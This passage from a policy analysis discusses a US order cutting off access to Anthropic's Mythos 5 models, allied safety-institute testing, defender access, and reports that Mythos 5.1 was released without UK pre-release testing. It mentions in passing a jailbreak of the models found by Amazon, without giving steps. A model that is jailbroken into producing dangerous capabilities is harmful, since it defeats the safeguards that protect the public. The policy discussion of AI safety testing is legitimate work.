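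Shared testing could have changed the order. Britain's AI Security Institute already knew both models, so it might have been able to compare Amazon's jailbreak with its own results by Monday, June 15, when Anthropic met government researchers in Washington. But the order cut off foreign safety institutes along with everyone else. A British result would have been more independent than an NSA check that only repeated Amazon's steps, although Britain had its own reason to find the models safe because it was lobbying to get them back. If the institute had confirmed a serious danger, allies would have had much less reason to call the order arbitrary.

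Continued access for defenders would have helped allies most in practice. Lutnick could have licensed a few allied cyber agencies and safety institutes to use Mythos 5 from the first day. Instead, US organizations waited two weeks, and Anthropic was still working with the government to add international partners on July 1. The dispute over the South Korean telecommunications firm shows the risk of giving foreign organizations access, since US officials distrusted a customer that Anthropic had approved. Starting with government bodies that both countries had vetted would have reduced that risk, but it would have left out private hospitals and banks.

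Allied testers have since lost some access to new models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing, although similar US organizations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either. It quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who expects this to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Britain cannot independently check the next emergency order if its testers have never seen the model, so its negotiators could ask for guaranteed access before release in exchange for the expertise Burnham is offering.
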